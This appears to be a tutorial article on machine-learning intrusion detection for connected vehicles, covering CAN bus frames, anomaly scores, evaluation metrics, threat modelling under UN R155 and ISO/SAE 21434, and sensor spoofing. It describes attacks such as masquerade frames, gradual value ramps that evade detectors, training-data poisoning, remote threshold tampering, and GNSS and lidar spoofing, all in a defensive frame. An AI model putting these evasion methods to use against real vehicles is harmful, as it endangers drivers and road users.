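# Securing machine-learning intrusion detection in connected and autonomous vehicles

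## Vehicle networks, sensors and intrusion detectors

A connected vehicle exchanges data with computers outside it, usually over a mobile-phone network, and an autonomous vehicle does some or all of the driving itself. Both depend on electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each run one function such as braking or engine control, and on the wiring that carries data between them. An attacker who reaches that wiring can change how the vehicle behaves. In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek attacked a Jeep Cherokee remotely. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) credits this attack with bringing the problem to prominence. An intrusion detection system (IDS, or detector) is software that watches network traffic or sensor readings and raises an alert when they suggest an attack.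 Many detectors use machine learning to build a model of normal traffic from recordings, because nobody can list every attack in advance.

A conventional car has about 100 electronic control units (ECUs) (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles*). Most of their traffic runs over the Controller Area Network (CAN), which consists of a shared pair of wires and a message format. The supplier Bosch released CAN in 1986 to reduce point-to-point cabling.

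### A reading from the wheel to the bus

Clemson University's *Wheel Speed Sensors* describes how a toothed steel ring turns with the wheel beneath a magnetic sensor, which registers each tooth as it passes. If the ring has 48 teeth and the tyre rolls 2 metres per turn, then at 50 km/h about 6.9 turns and 333 teeth pass the sensor every second. The ECU that runs anti-lock braking or stability control receives the signal, converts the count into a speed and puts it on the CAN bus for other ECUs to use.

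Cars vary in how they encode speed on the bus. Colorado State University's *Interpreting the CAN data for a 2010 Toyota Camry* describes one example. Every 0.01 seconds, the Camry broadcasts a six-byte message with the identifier 0B0 (hexadecimal, or base 16, for 176). Bytes 1 and 2 give the speed of one wheel and bytes 3 and 4 that of another, in steps of 0.01 km/h. A speed of 50 km/h is therefore sent as 5,000, or 13 88 in hexadecimal.

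Engineers call one CAN message a frame, its data bytes the payload, and each value encoded in the payload a signal. *CANcept* (2026), which presents a tool for generating CAN traffic, gives the rule that turns raw bits into a physical value:

physical value = raw value × factor + offset

The Camry's wheel speed signal has a factor of 0.01 and an offset of 0, but other vehicles use different factors. *The CAN signal specification for the AGL virtual car*, an open specification published by the software project Automotive Grade Linux, defines a 15-bit speed signal with a factor of 0.015625, so 50 km/h becomes 3,200.

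Manufacturers keep these definitions secret, according to *CAN-D* (2020), which presents a method for recovering them from recorded traffic. The Colorado State engineers therefore had to work out the Camry's factor. They plotted the raw numbers from a test drive, saw a peak of 8,600 where a satellite-based recorder showed about 86 km/h, and inferred a factor of 0.01. Anyone who builds a detector without the manufacturer's help has the same problem with every signal in the car, so some detectors work on undecoded bytes.

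### Frames, priority and the missing sender

A classical CAN frame starts with an identifier of 11 bits, or 29 in the extended format. A length code follows, then a payload of zero to eight bytes, a checksum for detecting transmission errors, and a slot in which receivers acknowledge the frame. The identifier also determines which node may transmit when several try at once. *Controller Area Network classic (CAN CC)*, an overview by the industry group CAN in Automation, describes this procedure, called arbitration. Each node sends its identifier bit by bit while monitoring the wires. A 0 is electrically dominant and overwrites a 1, so a node that sends a 1 but detects a 0 stops at once and tries again after the winning frame.

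On the Camry, engine speed has the identifier 2C4, or 010 1100 0100 in binary, and wheel speed has 0B0, or 000 1011 0000. If both frames start together, their first bits match, but at the second bit the wheel-speed ECU sends 0 and the engine ECU sends 1. The engine ECU then stops transmitting, and the wheel-speed frame continues undamaged. The lowest identifier always takes priority, which suits urgent braking data but also lets a malicious node crowd out the others by continuously sending frames with low identifiers.

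A CAN frame does not identify its sender. According to Bosch's *CAN Specification Version 2.0* (1991), the identifier describes the meaning of the data, nodes use no station addresses, and any node may start to transmit when the bus is free. Each receiver selects the frames it needs by their identifiers and acts on them. Designers normally assign each identifier to one ECU, but the protocol cannot enforce this, so a compromised entertainment unit can broadcast a frame with identifier 0B0 and a false speed. The checksum offers no protection, because any node can compute a correct one for a false frame, and the acknowledgement confirms only that the frame arrived intact. Sghaier and colleagues describe how thieves stole a Toyota RAV4 in 2022 by attacking its CAN bus.

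Newer networks carry more data. CAN FD, introduced in 2012, allows payloads of up to 64 bytes, and CiA's *CAN dictionary* (2026) lists a third generation, CAN XL, which became part of the international standard in 2024. Some manufacturers are also replacing many single-purpose ECUs with a few zonal controllers, each serving one area of the car and connected by Ethernet to a central computer. Vehicles with these changes still need detectors. Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 papers on CAN attacks and defences, then examined CAN FD, CAN XL and an automotive form of Ethernet. They found that most causes of CAN's insecurity are common to in-vehicle networks, including the newer ones.

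### From the bus to the cloud

The wheel speed leaves the car through the telematics unit, an ECU with a modem. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) describes the unit's connections to the other ECUs over CAN, to phones over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and to the manufacturer's cloud over 4G or 5G. In many cars, a gateway between the telematics unit and the CAN buses passes frames from one network to another. The readings and status data that reach the cloud are called telemetry.

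The cloud rarely receives all of a vehicle's data. A single identifier with a frame every 0.01 seconds produces 360,000 frames an hour. In the telemetry service documented by the Android Open Source Project, the manufacturer writes a "campaign" in the cloud that specifies which data to collect, how to process them and when to report. Software in the vehicle processes the data and uploads only the result. If a campaign specifies the average wheel speed once a second, the software reduces 100 readings to one. If five of those readings falsely show 80 km/h while the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the uploaded average is 51.5 km/h, which looks like ordinary driving.

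Securing the mobile link does not correct false data that entered earlier on the CAN bus. In the cloud design in AWS's *CM-S03 Vehicle data management and insights*, each vehicle proves its identity to the server with its own digital certificate. The certificate identifies the vehicle but does not verify its readings, so the vehicle sends a false speed from the CAN bus under the same valid certificate as a true one.

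### What the other sensors measure

Wheel speed is one of several measurements of the vehicle's motion and surroundings, and the overlap between them gives a defender something to compare.

| Sensor | What it measures | Common sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning (GNSS, which includes GPS) | Absolute position | Low update rate |
| Inertial unit | Acceleration and rotation, each in three dimensions | Small errors accumulate in speed and position |
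| Wheel speed | Wheel rotation, and from it forward speed | Skidding, wrong wheel diameter, very low speed |
| Camera | Colour, texture and shape in an image | Darkness, glare, fog; a single camera gives no direct depth |
| Radar | Distance and relative velocity, from reflected radio waves | Coarse spatial detail |
| Lidar | Three-dimensional shape, from reflected laser light | Heavy rain, fog and snow |

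*Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), a survey of how vehicles locate themselves, describes the limits of inertial (motion) sensors. Their errors grow quickly because software must add up acceleration once to get speed and twice to get position. After a minute, an uncorrected constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared produces a speed error of 3 metres per second and a position error of 90 metres. Viktor and Kiss (2026) describe the limits of cameras, radar and lidar in *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, and conclude that no single sensor is reliable in all conditions.

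Sensor readings can also differ when there is no attack. When the Colorado State driver braked hard enough to trigger the anti-lock system, the Camry's wheel sensors at times showed a lower speed than the external recorder. A detector that treats any such difference as an attack will raise a false alert during emergency braking.

### Kinds of detector

A signature detector compares traffic with patterns of known attacks and raises an alert on a match, for instance when messages with one very low identifier flood the bus. It is fast and its alerts are easy to explain, but it misses any attack that nobody has described. An anomaly detector compares traffic with a model of normal traffic and raises an alert when the two differ. It can catch new attacks, but it also raises alerts on harmless events that were missing from its training data.

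Detectors also differ in their inputs. *CANMentor* (2026) lists identifiers, payloads, timestamps and the intervals between frames as possible inputs for a CAN detector. A timing detector, also called "flow-based", ignores the payload and uses intervals, counts and the order of identifiers. If an attacker adds false 0B0 frames at the genuine rate, the bus carries 200 of them a second instead of 100, and the average interval drops from 10 milliseconds to 5. A timing detector can detect this change without using the wheel speeds in the frames. Another approach records which identifiers usually follow one another, and it needs little computation, so it suits a small ECU.

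Timing-based detection fails in a masquerade attack, where the attacker silences the genuine ECU and sends false frames on its schedule, because a frame expected every 10 milliseconds still arrives on time. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, explain that detecting such an attack requires analysing the payload or the physical properties of the electrical signal. A payload detector examines the bytes or the decoded signals, so it can flag a wheel speed that jumps from 50 to 80 km/h in a hundredth of a second, whatever the timing. This takes more computation, and the model is specific to one vehicle's encoding. Hybrid detectors use both timing and payload. The choice of detector depends on which attacks the defender expects. A payload detector alone can miss a silenced ECU, since there is no payload to examine.

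### Anomaly scores and thresholds

Most learned detectors compute an anomaly score, which measures how far the data depart from the normal patterns the model has learned, and raise an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. Longari and colleagues describe two common ways of computing the score, both using models trained only on normal traffic.

A predictor forecasts the next value from earlier ones. Research systems often use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries information forward from earlier inputs. A simpler predictor could assume that the last change repeats, so after wheel speeds of 50.10 and 50.20 km/h it would forecast 50.30. The difference between the next reading and the forecast is called the residual. If the next reading is 50.33, the residual is 0.03, but if a false frame gives 80.00, it is 29.70. If the score is the absolute size of the residual,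 the false frame scores almost a thousand times as high as the normal reading.

An autoencoder compresses a set of values into fewer numbers, then reconstructs an approximation of the originals from them. Because it has learned to compress only normal data, it reconstructs abnormal data badly. A toy version could receive four wheel speeds, keep only their average and return that average for every wheel. For speeds of 50.0, 50.2, 49.9 and 50.1 km/h, the average is 50.05 km/h and the mean squared error between input and reconstruction is 0.0125. If the first speed changes to 80.0 km/h, the average rises to 57.55 km/h and the error rises to 168.

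The two toy models miss different attacks. If false frames raise all four wheel speeds by 30 km/h at once, the autoencoder's score stays at 0.0125, because the relation between the wheels has not changed. The predictor detects the jump at first, but once two false readings of 80.00 fill its memory, it forecasts 80.00 and the third false frame scores zero. Real models use more signals and longer histories to reduce these weaknesses. CANet, one of the designs that Koltai and colleagues tested, runs a separate LSTM for each identifier, merges their outputs into one description of the vehicle's state, and reconstructs every signal from it. CANShield arranges many signals over time in a two-dimensional grid, much like an image, and reconstructs the grid.

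Developers usually set the threshold using attack-free data that the model did not see in training. For example, they might score 10,000 normal frames and choose a threshold that only 10 exceed, a false-alert rate of 0.1%. At 100 frames a second, that rate still produces a false alert every ten seconds on average, or 360 an hour, from one identifier in one car. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more attacks, and no setting avoids this trade-off.

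### Measuring a detector

Every decision a detector makes falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is an attack that raises an alert, and a false negative (FN) is an attack that raises none. A false positive (FP) is an alert with no attack behind it, and a true negative (TN) is normal traffic that passes without one. The table of these counts is the confusion matrix. Here is an invented one for 10,000 frames, of which 100 belong to an attack:

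| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attack frames (100) | 10 (TP) | 90 (FN) |
| Normal frames (9,900) | 90 (FP) | 9,810 (TN) |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is (10 + 9,810) / 10,000 = 98.2%. The other measures are much less flattering:

- Recall, the share of attacks detected: TP / (TP + FN) = 10 / 100 = 10%.
- Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks: TP / (TP + FP) = 10 / 100 = 10%.
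- False-positive rate, the share of normal frames that raise an alert: FP / (FP + TN) = 90 / 9,900 = 0.9%.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four counts into one score between -1 and 1, where 0 means no better than chance:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √(alerts × non-alerts × attack frames × normal frames)

The four numbers under the square root are the column and row totals of the table: 100 alerts (TP + FP), 9,900 frames without an alert (FN + TN), 100 attack frames and 9,900 normal ones.

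With these counts, the numerator is 10 × 9,810 − 90 × 90 = 90,000 and the denominator is 990,000, so the MCC is 0.09. The detector is close to useless, but its accuracy is high because 99% of the frames are normal.

Software that never raises an alert would score 99.0% accuracy on the same frames, higher than this detector. A much better detector that caught 90 of the 100 attack frames, with the same 90 false positives, would also score 99.0%. Although their accuracy is identical, their MCCs differ. The better detector has an MCC of 0.67, while the silent software is assigned 0 by convention because the formula would divide by zero.

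Another popular measure, the F1 score, combines precision and recall as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It leaves out true negatives, so it can mislead when attacks are common. In one test, Koltai and colleagues obtained an F1 of 79.58% and an MCC of 0.00. A program that raised an alert on everything would get the same scores on data in which about 66% of the items were attacks.

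## Writing the threat model

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, by what means and for what purpose. Developers need one before choosing a detector design because every design misses some attacks, whether it examines timing or payload. For a vehicle detector, five entries are enough: what the defender protects, where the attacker is positioned, what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows and what the attacker wants.

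The example is a detector that monitors the Camry's wheel-speed frames (identifier 0B0). It sends alerts to a vehicle security operations centre (VSOC), the team and systems that receive, investigate and respond to security events from a whole fleet.

### What the defender protects

Each entry in the threat model's list of what to protect should be specific enough to test, which "the car" is not. A usable entry names a thing and a property, for instance that the wheel speed reaching the braking ECU is the speed the sensor measured. This property is sensor-data integrity, which means that a reading reflects what the sensor measured and nobody has altered it at the sensor, on the network or on the way to the cloud. Other entries may concern availability (the frames arrive in time) or confidentiality (outsiders cannot read where the car has been).

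The detector also belongs on the list of possible targets. An attacker might alter its learned model, threshold, training recordings, event log or reporting channel, in some cases without sending any false frames.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets the cybersecurity rules that a new vehicle type must meet for approval in the countries that apply them. Its Annex 5 lists possible effects of an attack, from unsafe driving and functions that stop working to breaches of data integrity. The list also includes altered software with no operational effect, which is easy to forget. A car whose detector has a sabotaged threshold fits this description because it drives normally until the next attack.

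### Where the attacker stands

The attacker can change different things from each position and leaves different traces on the CAN bus. The numbers in the third column refer to the threats in Annex 5.

| Position | What the attacker can change there | Annex 5 | What a CAN detector sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the sensor | The reading, before it becomes a frame | 32.1 | Normal timing, false values |
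| On the bus | Frames | 11.1, 24.1 | Changes in timing, payload or both |
| In a neighbouring vehicle | Radio messages about position, speed or hazards | 4.1, 4.2, 11.2 | Often nothing, because the messages use another channel |
| In the phone app | Commands such as "unlock" | 16.1 | Genuine frames from a genuine ECU |
| In the cloud | Commands, updates, detector settings, stored data | 1 to 3, 12.1 | Genuine frames, or nothing |

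An attacker often starts in one position and ends in another. In 2015 Miller and Valasek started outside a Jeep Cherokee and reached its steering and brakes through the Uconnect infotainment system, as Volný's *Moderní auta mají nebezpečné slabiny. Hackeři mohou ovládnout vaše brzdy* recounts. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to install a software fix, according to Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik*. A threat model that listed only "attacker on the bus" would omit the entry from outside through Uconnect.

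A decade later, the security firm PCAutomotive took remote control of a 2020 Nissan Leaf, again through the infotainment system. Jeffrey's *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely* lists ten flaws that made the attack possible, including poor filtering of traffic between CAN buses. The attack needed some action by the driver. The firm reported the flaws to Nissan before disclosing them.

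An attacker who takes over an owner's phone app account may not need to send false frames. Manufacturers' apps let owners start or stop the engine, unlock the doors and locate the car (*Connected and Exposed*, 2025), and the attacker can use the same functions. IT Pro's *Hyundai vulnerability allowed remote hacking of locks, engine* describes a flaw that allowed this, which Hyundai countered within days of hearing about it. Earlier that year, some of the same researchers had tested similar apps from several brands, all of which relied on one supplier, SiriusXM Connected Vehicle Services. An app therefore involves more parties than the owner and the manufacturer. *Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025) lists the components involved as the phone, the app, the app's servers, the car and the servers that communicate with the car.

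The Volkswagen case was entirely a cloud exposure. In December 2024, researchers revealed that data on about 800,000 of the group's electric vehicles had been accessible online. GSMinfo's *В современных автомобилях обнаружили опасное уязвимое место* reports that the data included GPS positions, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses, and that security specialists found the exposure after a tip-off. New Atlas' *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers* writes that "attackers" used a supplier's unsecured cloud credentials, but also that the gap was closed before any known malicious use. The latter fits GSMinfo's account better. Either way, a detector on the cars' CAN buses could not have caught the exposure, because it involved no false frames.

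### How much weight to give the cloud

Once an incident has shown that an attacker's position is possible, counts of flaws give a rough idea of how common it is. Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron and three colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 flaws in automotive software reported from January 2022 to September 2024. Their study was published in *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026. According to Sözcü, the team took the records from the US National Vulnerability Database and checked them against other security sources.

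External applications (websites, phone apps and cloud services) accounted for 36.2% of the flaws, or about 150. Software built into the vehicle came next with 23.5%, according to Volný. The external share was nearly three times the share found in earlier research covering 2010 to 2019. TRT Haber's *Arabanızın en büyük güvenlik zafiyeti beklenmedik bir yerde olabilir* reports that the team applied the earlier study's method to the newer records, which makes the two shares comparable.

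These are reported flaws, not attacks. Market Business News points out that the tripling is a change in the make-up of the reports and does not measure a driver's chance of being attacked. The share could rise because more people test websites, or because cars depend on more of them. An earlier study, Basu and Staron (2025), describes how automotive software has grown from embedded code to include web and mobile applications and the cloud. Sözcü reports that only 17 automotive flaws from the period appear in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

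Security competitions offer a different kind of evidence because contestants have to make an attack work. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* sorts flaws from such competitions into six threat types, including the breach of private data, and four risk levels. It treats cloud platforms and mobile apps as parts of a connected vehicle, alongside infotainment and driver assistance. The vehicle's own networks are more prominent in a quarterly count by the security firm PCA. SecurityBrief UK reports that in-vehicle Ethernet was the most common of PCA's 14 entry methods, with 25% of the flaws, but also that PCA links flaws in vehicles to weaknesses in cloud services and mobile apps. Percentages like PCA's and Basu's depend on where people looked, so they are a reason to include the app and the cloud in the threat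 model but not a guide to dividing a security budget.

A long list of flaws is also a poor guide to how many of them an attacker can use. In *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems*, Simon, Hammi and colleagues (2026) analysed the software that runs dashboards and driver assistance. According to Help Net Security's *The automotive software vulnerabilities hiding in your dashboard* (2026), their scanner found 1,203 known flaws in one version of Automotive Grade Linux and eight in a leaner system, Eclipse S-CORE. The researchers then tried one attack on three platforms, targeting a protocol that helps programs find each other's services. The attack disabled a service on two platforms and failed on Android Automotive, probably because that platform varies its port numbers. The tests ran in software containers on a lab bench, without the manufacturers' hardware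 protections, so a real car might resist the attack better.

Suppliers also belong in the threat model because their code is part of the product. Basu's team scanned 20 open-source projects and found 827 vulnerable libraries (reusable pieces of code). *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recommends combining automatic code analysis with software bills of materials, which list every component in a product.

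AI may speed up the search for such flaws. Black & White Path, in *16 CVEs Reveal Hidden Risks in Automotive Open‑Source Components*, describes 16 flaws in small libraries for CAN and related protocols that became public on 1 May 2026, and links them to AI-assisted research. This evidence is weak and concerns libraries rather than cars on the road. A faster search would affect the risk ratings below, which depend on how much time and skill an attack takes.

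### What the attacker can change

On the bus, three attacks cover most of what a detector has to deal with. In a fabrication attack, the attacker adds false frames while the genuine ECU continues to transmit. In a suspension attack, the attacker silences an ECU. A masquerade attack, introduced earlier, combines the two. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the attacker wants to report 80, the 0B0 traffic looks like this:

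| Attack | Frames in one second | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50, 50, 50, 50 … |
| Fabrication at the genuine rate | 200 | 50, 80, 50, 80 … |
| Suspension | 0 | None |
| Masquerade | 100 | 80, 80, 80, 80 … |

Fabrication is harder to detect when the attacker sends fewer frames. One false frame a second raises the count from 100 to 101, which a detector that only counts frames may miss. But the false frame also splits one 10-millisecond gap into two shorter ones, perhaps of 4 and 6 milliseconds, which a detector that measures every interval could still detect.

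Suspension exposes a flaw in programs that run only when a frame arrives. With no 0B0 frames, such a program never raises an alert. A timer that expires after, say, three missed frames (30 milliseconds) fixes this. At 50 km/h the car travels about 40 centimetres in that time.

In a masquerade attack, the attacker can avoid even the sudden jump in speed by changing the false value gradually. Suppose the false speed starts at the true value of 50 km/h and rises by 0.02 km/h with each frame. It reaches 80 km/h after 1,500 frames, or 15 seconds, an acceleration that any car can manage. The simple predictor described earlier, which assumes that the last change repeats, has a residual of 0.02 on the first false frame and zero after that, compared with 0.03 on an ordinary frame. To detect this attack, the defender needs a measurement that the attacker does not control, such as the speed from the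 satellite receiver.

This entry should therefore also state what the attacker *cannot* change. An example is "Can send any frame on the chassis bus, but cannot alter the satellite receiver or the frames on the engine bus." A developer can then design the detector to rely on the sources listed as safe, and a tester can check whether they are. If one compromised gateway can rewrite the frames on both buses, comparing the two offers no protection.

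An attacker can do the same three things to telemetry: add false reports, block genuine ones, or block them and send substitutes. Someone who has stolen a vehicle's digital certificate can send the substitutes under that vehicle's identity.

### What the attacker knows

Researchers distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole detector, including its inputs, design, learned parameters and threshold. A grey-box attacker knows part of it, such as the training data or the type of model. A black-box attacker knows neither the design nor the training data.

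Suppose the wheel-speed detector raises an alert when the residual exceeds 1 km/h. A white-box attacker can keep the residual of every false frame at 0.9 km/h and calculate in advance that no alert will follow. A grey-box attacker with recordings from the same car model can train a substitute detector and design an attack against it, but the attack may not work on the real detector. A black-box attacker has to guess, and each wrong guess may raise an alert. But the attacker may not learn of the alert, because the detector can send it to the VSOC without showing anything in the car.

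An attacker's knowledge of the detector is separate from their access to the bus. An engineer who has read the detector's source code has white-box knowledge but cannot carry out an attack without a way to put frames on the bus. A thief with a purchased device may be able to send frames without knowing that a detector exists.

Assuming a black-box attacker makes a detector look stronger than it is, so a developer needs to justify that assumption. Anyone can buy the car and record its traffic, and published methods can recover many signal definitions from such recordings. Annex 5 lists extracting proprietary software (19.1) and cryptographic keys (19.3) from a vehicle as threats. A cautious threat model assumes that every attacker has at least grey-box knowledge, and that an attacker who has copied the detector's software from an ECU has white-box knowledge.

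### What the attacker wants

The attacker's aim determines which attacks are worth attempting. A thief who wants to open the doors and start the engine may not care about an alert that arrives ten minutes later, but an attacker who wants to track someone needs to prevent any alert. Jeffrey sees little practical use in driving the Leaf remotely, since the attacker cannot see the road and could only cause random harm, and considers recorded conversations and location data more valuable. For a safety engineer, the risk of random harm is still enough reason to keep remote driving in the threat model.

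The owner can also be the attacker. Annex 5 lists the falsification of driving data such as mileage as a threat (20.4), and an owner might do this before selling the car. Owners have physical access for as long as they like, and they can disconnect the modem.

Besides these aims, an attacker may have one of four aims against the detector itself:

- **Evasion:** altering an attack so that the trained detector misses it. The slow rise from 50 to 80 km/h is an example.
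- **Induced false alarms:** causing alerts when nothing else is wrong, so that staff waste time or stop believing the detector. If they respond by raising the threshold from 1 to 5 km/h, a later attack has more room.
- **Poisoning:** corrupting the data or updates from which the detector learns. If the manufacturer retrains it every month on telemetry, false readings that pass as normal this month become part of next month's definition of normal.
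- **Cutting off its reports:** blocking the modem, deleting the event log or disabling the server that receives alerts. The detector may work perfectly while the VSOC sees nothing.

The four attacks require different kinds of access. Evasion requires control over the attack traffic, while poisoning requires a way to tamper with the training data, possibly months before the attack. An attacker who only wants to block reports doesn't need to understand the model.

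Annex 5 covers these aims unevenly. It lists actions to circumvent monitoring systems (20.3), deletion or manipulation of event logs (21.1) and attacks that stop a back-end server from functioning (2.1), but no entry mentions corrupted training data. The regulation requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk", so a manufacturer that uses a learned detector still has to add poisoning to the list.

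### From threats to ranked risks

A threat model can easily contain a hundred threats, too many for a manufacturer to give equal attention. Manufacturers usually rank them through threat analysis and risk assessment, a procedure in ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. The analyst starts with an asset and the damage that would follow from an attack on it, then describes a threat that could cause that damage. The analyst next rates the safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts on road users separately, each as severe, major, moderate or negligible. The analyst also traces the paths an attacker could take and rates the feasibility of each from very low to high. Impact and feasibility together determine a risk value from 1 to 5, and the manufacturer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

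Threats for this procedure can come from Annex 5, whose Part A lists 30 numbered threats in seven groups. The first group concerns back-end servers, not the vehicle. Part B gives countermeasures for vehicles and Part C for systems outside them. Under Part B, measures to detect and recover from flooding of a CAN bus "shall be employed", while measures to detect malicious CAN messages only "should be considered".

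Approval authorities must refuse a vehicle type if the manufacturer did not consider all the threats in Part A. The effect of this rule is disputed. In Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* (2025), David Brumley, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, says that the standard concerns development, while the regulation concerns cars already in use, and that the manufacturers he has spoken to reduce the regulation to a written report. Brumley also runs a security company, and his evidence is anecdotal, but any threat model risks becoming mere paperwork. A reviewer can check for this by picking an entry and looking for the design decision or test that resulted from it.

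In one example, the asset is the integrity of the Camry's wheel speed. In the damage scenario, stability control acts on a false speed and the driver loses control on a bend. The threat is a masquerade attack on 0B0 by someone who has taken over the telematics unit through the mobile network, then passed through the gateway to the CAN bus. The safety impact is severe because someone could die.

For feasibility, an annex to the standard offers a points scheme with five factors, in which more points mean a harder attack. A total of 0 to 13 makes feasibility high, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The following ratings are invented, but the points are those of the scheme:

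| Factor | First attack by an expert team | With tools that save time and skill | After someone publishes the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to six months: 17 | Up to one month: 4 | Up to one week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the vehicle | Confidential: 7 | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
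| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **31** | **15** | **5** |
| **Feasibility** | Very low | Medium | High |
| **Risk, with severe impact** | **2** | **4** | **5** |

The car is the same in all three columns, but its risk value rises from 2 to 5 because attackers have learned more. This is why the regulation requires manufacturers to keep the assessment current. The middle column shows how AI tools could change a rating if they made flaws quicker and easier to find.

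The result is also sensitive to guesses. If the analyst in the middle column estimates that the attack would take five weeks instead of four, the time factor rises from 4 points to 17. The total becomes 28, feasibility drops to very low and the risk value falls from 4 to 2. A good assessment records the reason for each rating and shows how the result would change if that rating were one step higher or lower.

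The manufacturer now has to choose a treatment. The telematics unit has no reason to send wheel speeds, so the gateway can block 0B0 frames from that side, and a detector can look for false ones that get onto the bus anyway. Keeping the detector secret would not change the feasibility rating. If the attacker needed confidential knowledge of the detector, that would add 7 points and raise the total in the last column from 5 to 12, which is still in the range for high feasibility.

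The standard rates harm to road users but has no factor for the number of cars an attacker can reach. An attack that needs a cable in one car can therefore receive the same risk value as one that reaches 800,000 cars through a server. A manufacturer that runs a fleet service should record the number of exposed vehicles beside each rating.

### A model that stops at the bus

The most common failure is to describe the attacker on the CAN bus in detail but treat the cloud that receives the alerts as trusted. The cloud seems trustworthy because the link is encrypted, every vehicle has a certificate, and another department runs the servers.

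Suppose the VSOC can adjust detectors remotely, which it needs to do when a software update changes normal traffic. An attacker steals an employee's password and raises the wheel-speed threshold from 1 to 50 km/h across the fleet. Every car accepts the new setting because it comes from the genuine server over the encrypted link. A false frame that raises the reported speed from about 50 to 80 km/h still has a residual of 29.70, but it no longer triggers an alert. Tests limited to the bus would not have revealed this weakness.

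The two versions of the threat model differ in every entry:

| Entry | Model that stops at the bus | Corrected model adds |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender protects | Integrity of wheel-speed frames | Threshold, training data, alerts, stored locations |
| Where the attacker stands | In a compromised ECU | In a staff account, a phone app or a supplier's server |
| What the attacker can change | Frames on one bus | Detector settings, remote commands, telemetry |
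| What the attacker knows | Recorded traffic | The whole detector, if the cloud stores a copy |
| What the attacker wants | A false braking response without an alert | Blind detectors across the fleet, or owners' data |

The fourth row is easy to miss. A developer may reasonably assume that a thief in a car park knows nothing about the model, but an attacker who breaks into the server that distributes it gains both a new position and white-box knowledge, because they can download the model.

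Part C of Annex 5 calls for controls on back-end systems against dishonest staff (M1) and unauthorised access (M2). These make account theft less likely, but the vehicle also needs a defence in case they fail. The manufacturer can require a second person to approve changes to the detector, and can build limits into the car that no remote setting can override. If the car accepts only thresholds between 0.5 and 2 km/h, an attacker using the stolen account can still weaken the detector, but a residual of 29.70 km/h will raise an alert.

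## Checking whether sensor readings can be trusted

False wheel speeds that arrive on schedule and within the normal range look genuine until they conflict with a fixed limit, another sensor, a calculation of how the vehicle should be moving, or a model learned from recordings. Which of these checks helps depends on where the reading became false.

| Where the reading becomes false | Example | Check that can reveal it |
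|---|---|---|
| At the sensor | Counterfeit satellite signals shift the reported position | Comparison with a sensor that works on another physical principle |
| In the ECU | Altered software sends 80 km/h instead of 50 | Comparison with a sensor connected to a different ECU |
| On the bus | Added or substituted frames carry a false speed | Timing for added frames, comparison with data from another bus for substituted ones |
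| In a message from another vehicle | A neighbour reports braking that never happened | Comparison with the car's own radar and camera |

Cryptographic authentication of frames would help only with the third row. In the first two, the genuine ECU would authenticate a false value. A signature on a neighbour's message proves who sent it, but not that the contents are true.

### Deceiving satellite receivers, lidar and cameras

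A spoofed sensor correctly measures a counterfeit signal. Satellite receivers are vulnerable because civilian positioning signals are weak and generally carry no authentication, according to *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026). A sudden jump of 100 metres is easy to notice, so a careful attacker starts from the true position and slowly shifts the reported one away from it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). They describe this slow start as a common way to get past fusion software, which combines data from several sensors, and they consider the attacker's main difficulty to be keeping up the deception without a break. Shen and colleagues had already misled a production-grade fusion system in 2020,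 according to *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026), a second study by Sabir's team.

An attacker can deceive lidar with laser light that adds false points to its three-dimensional picture or hides real ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on software that locates a vehicle by matching successive lidar scans. Earlier attacks had worked mainly in places with few distinctive shapes. In simulations based on recordings from a university campus, the new attack caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for an older method. The attacker must know the vehicle's route and the lidar's scan pattern, and newer lidars that randomise the timing of their pulses may resist the attack. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how ordinary flat mirrors made objects appear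 or disappear and caused hazardous manoeuvres in Autoware, an open-source driving system. Random timing should not help against mirrors, because a mirror returns the lidar's own pulses.

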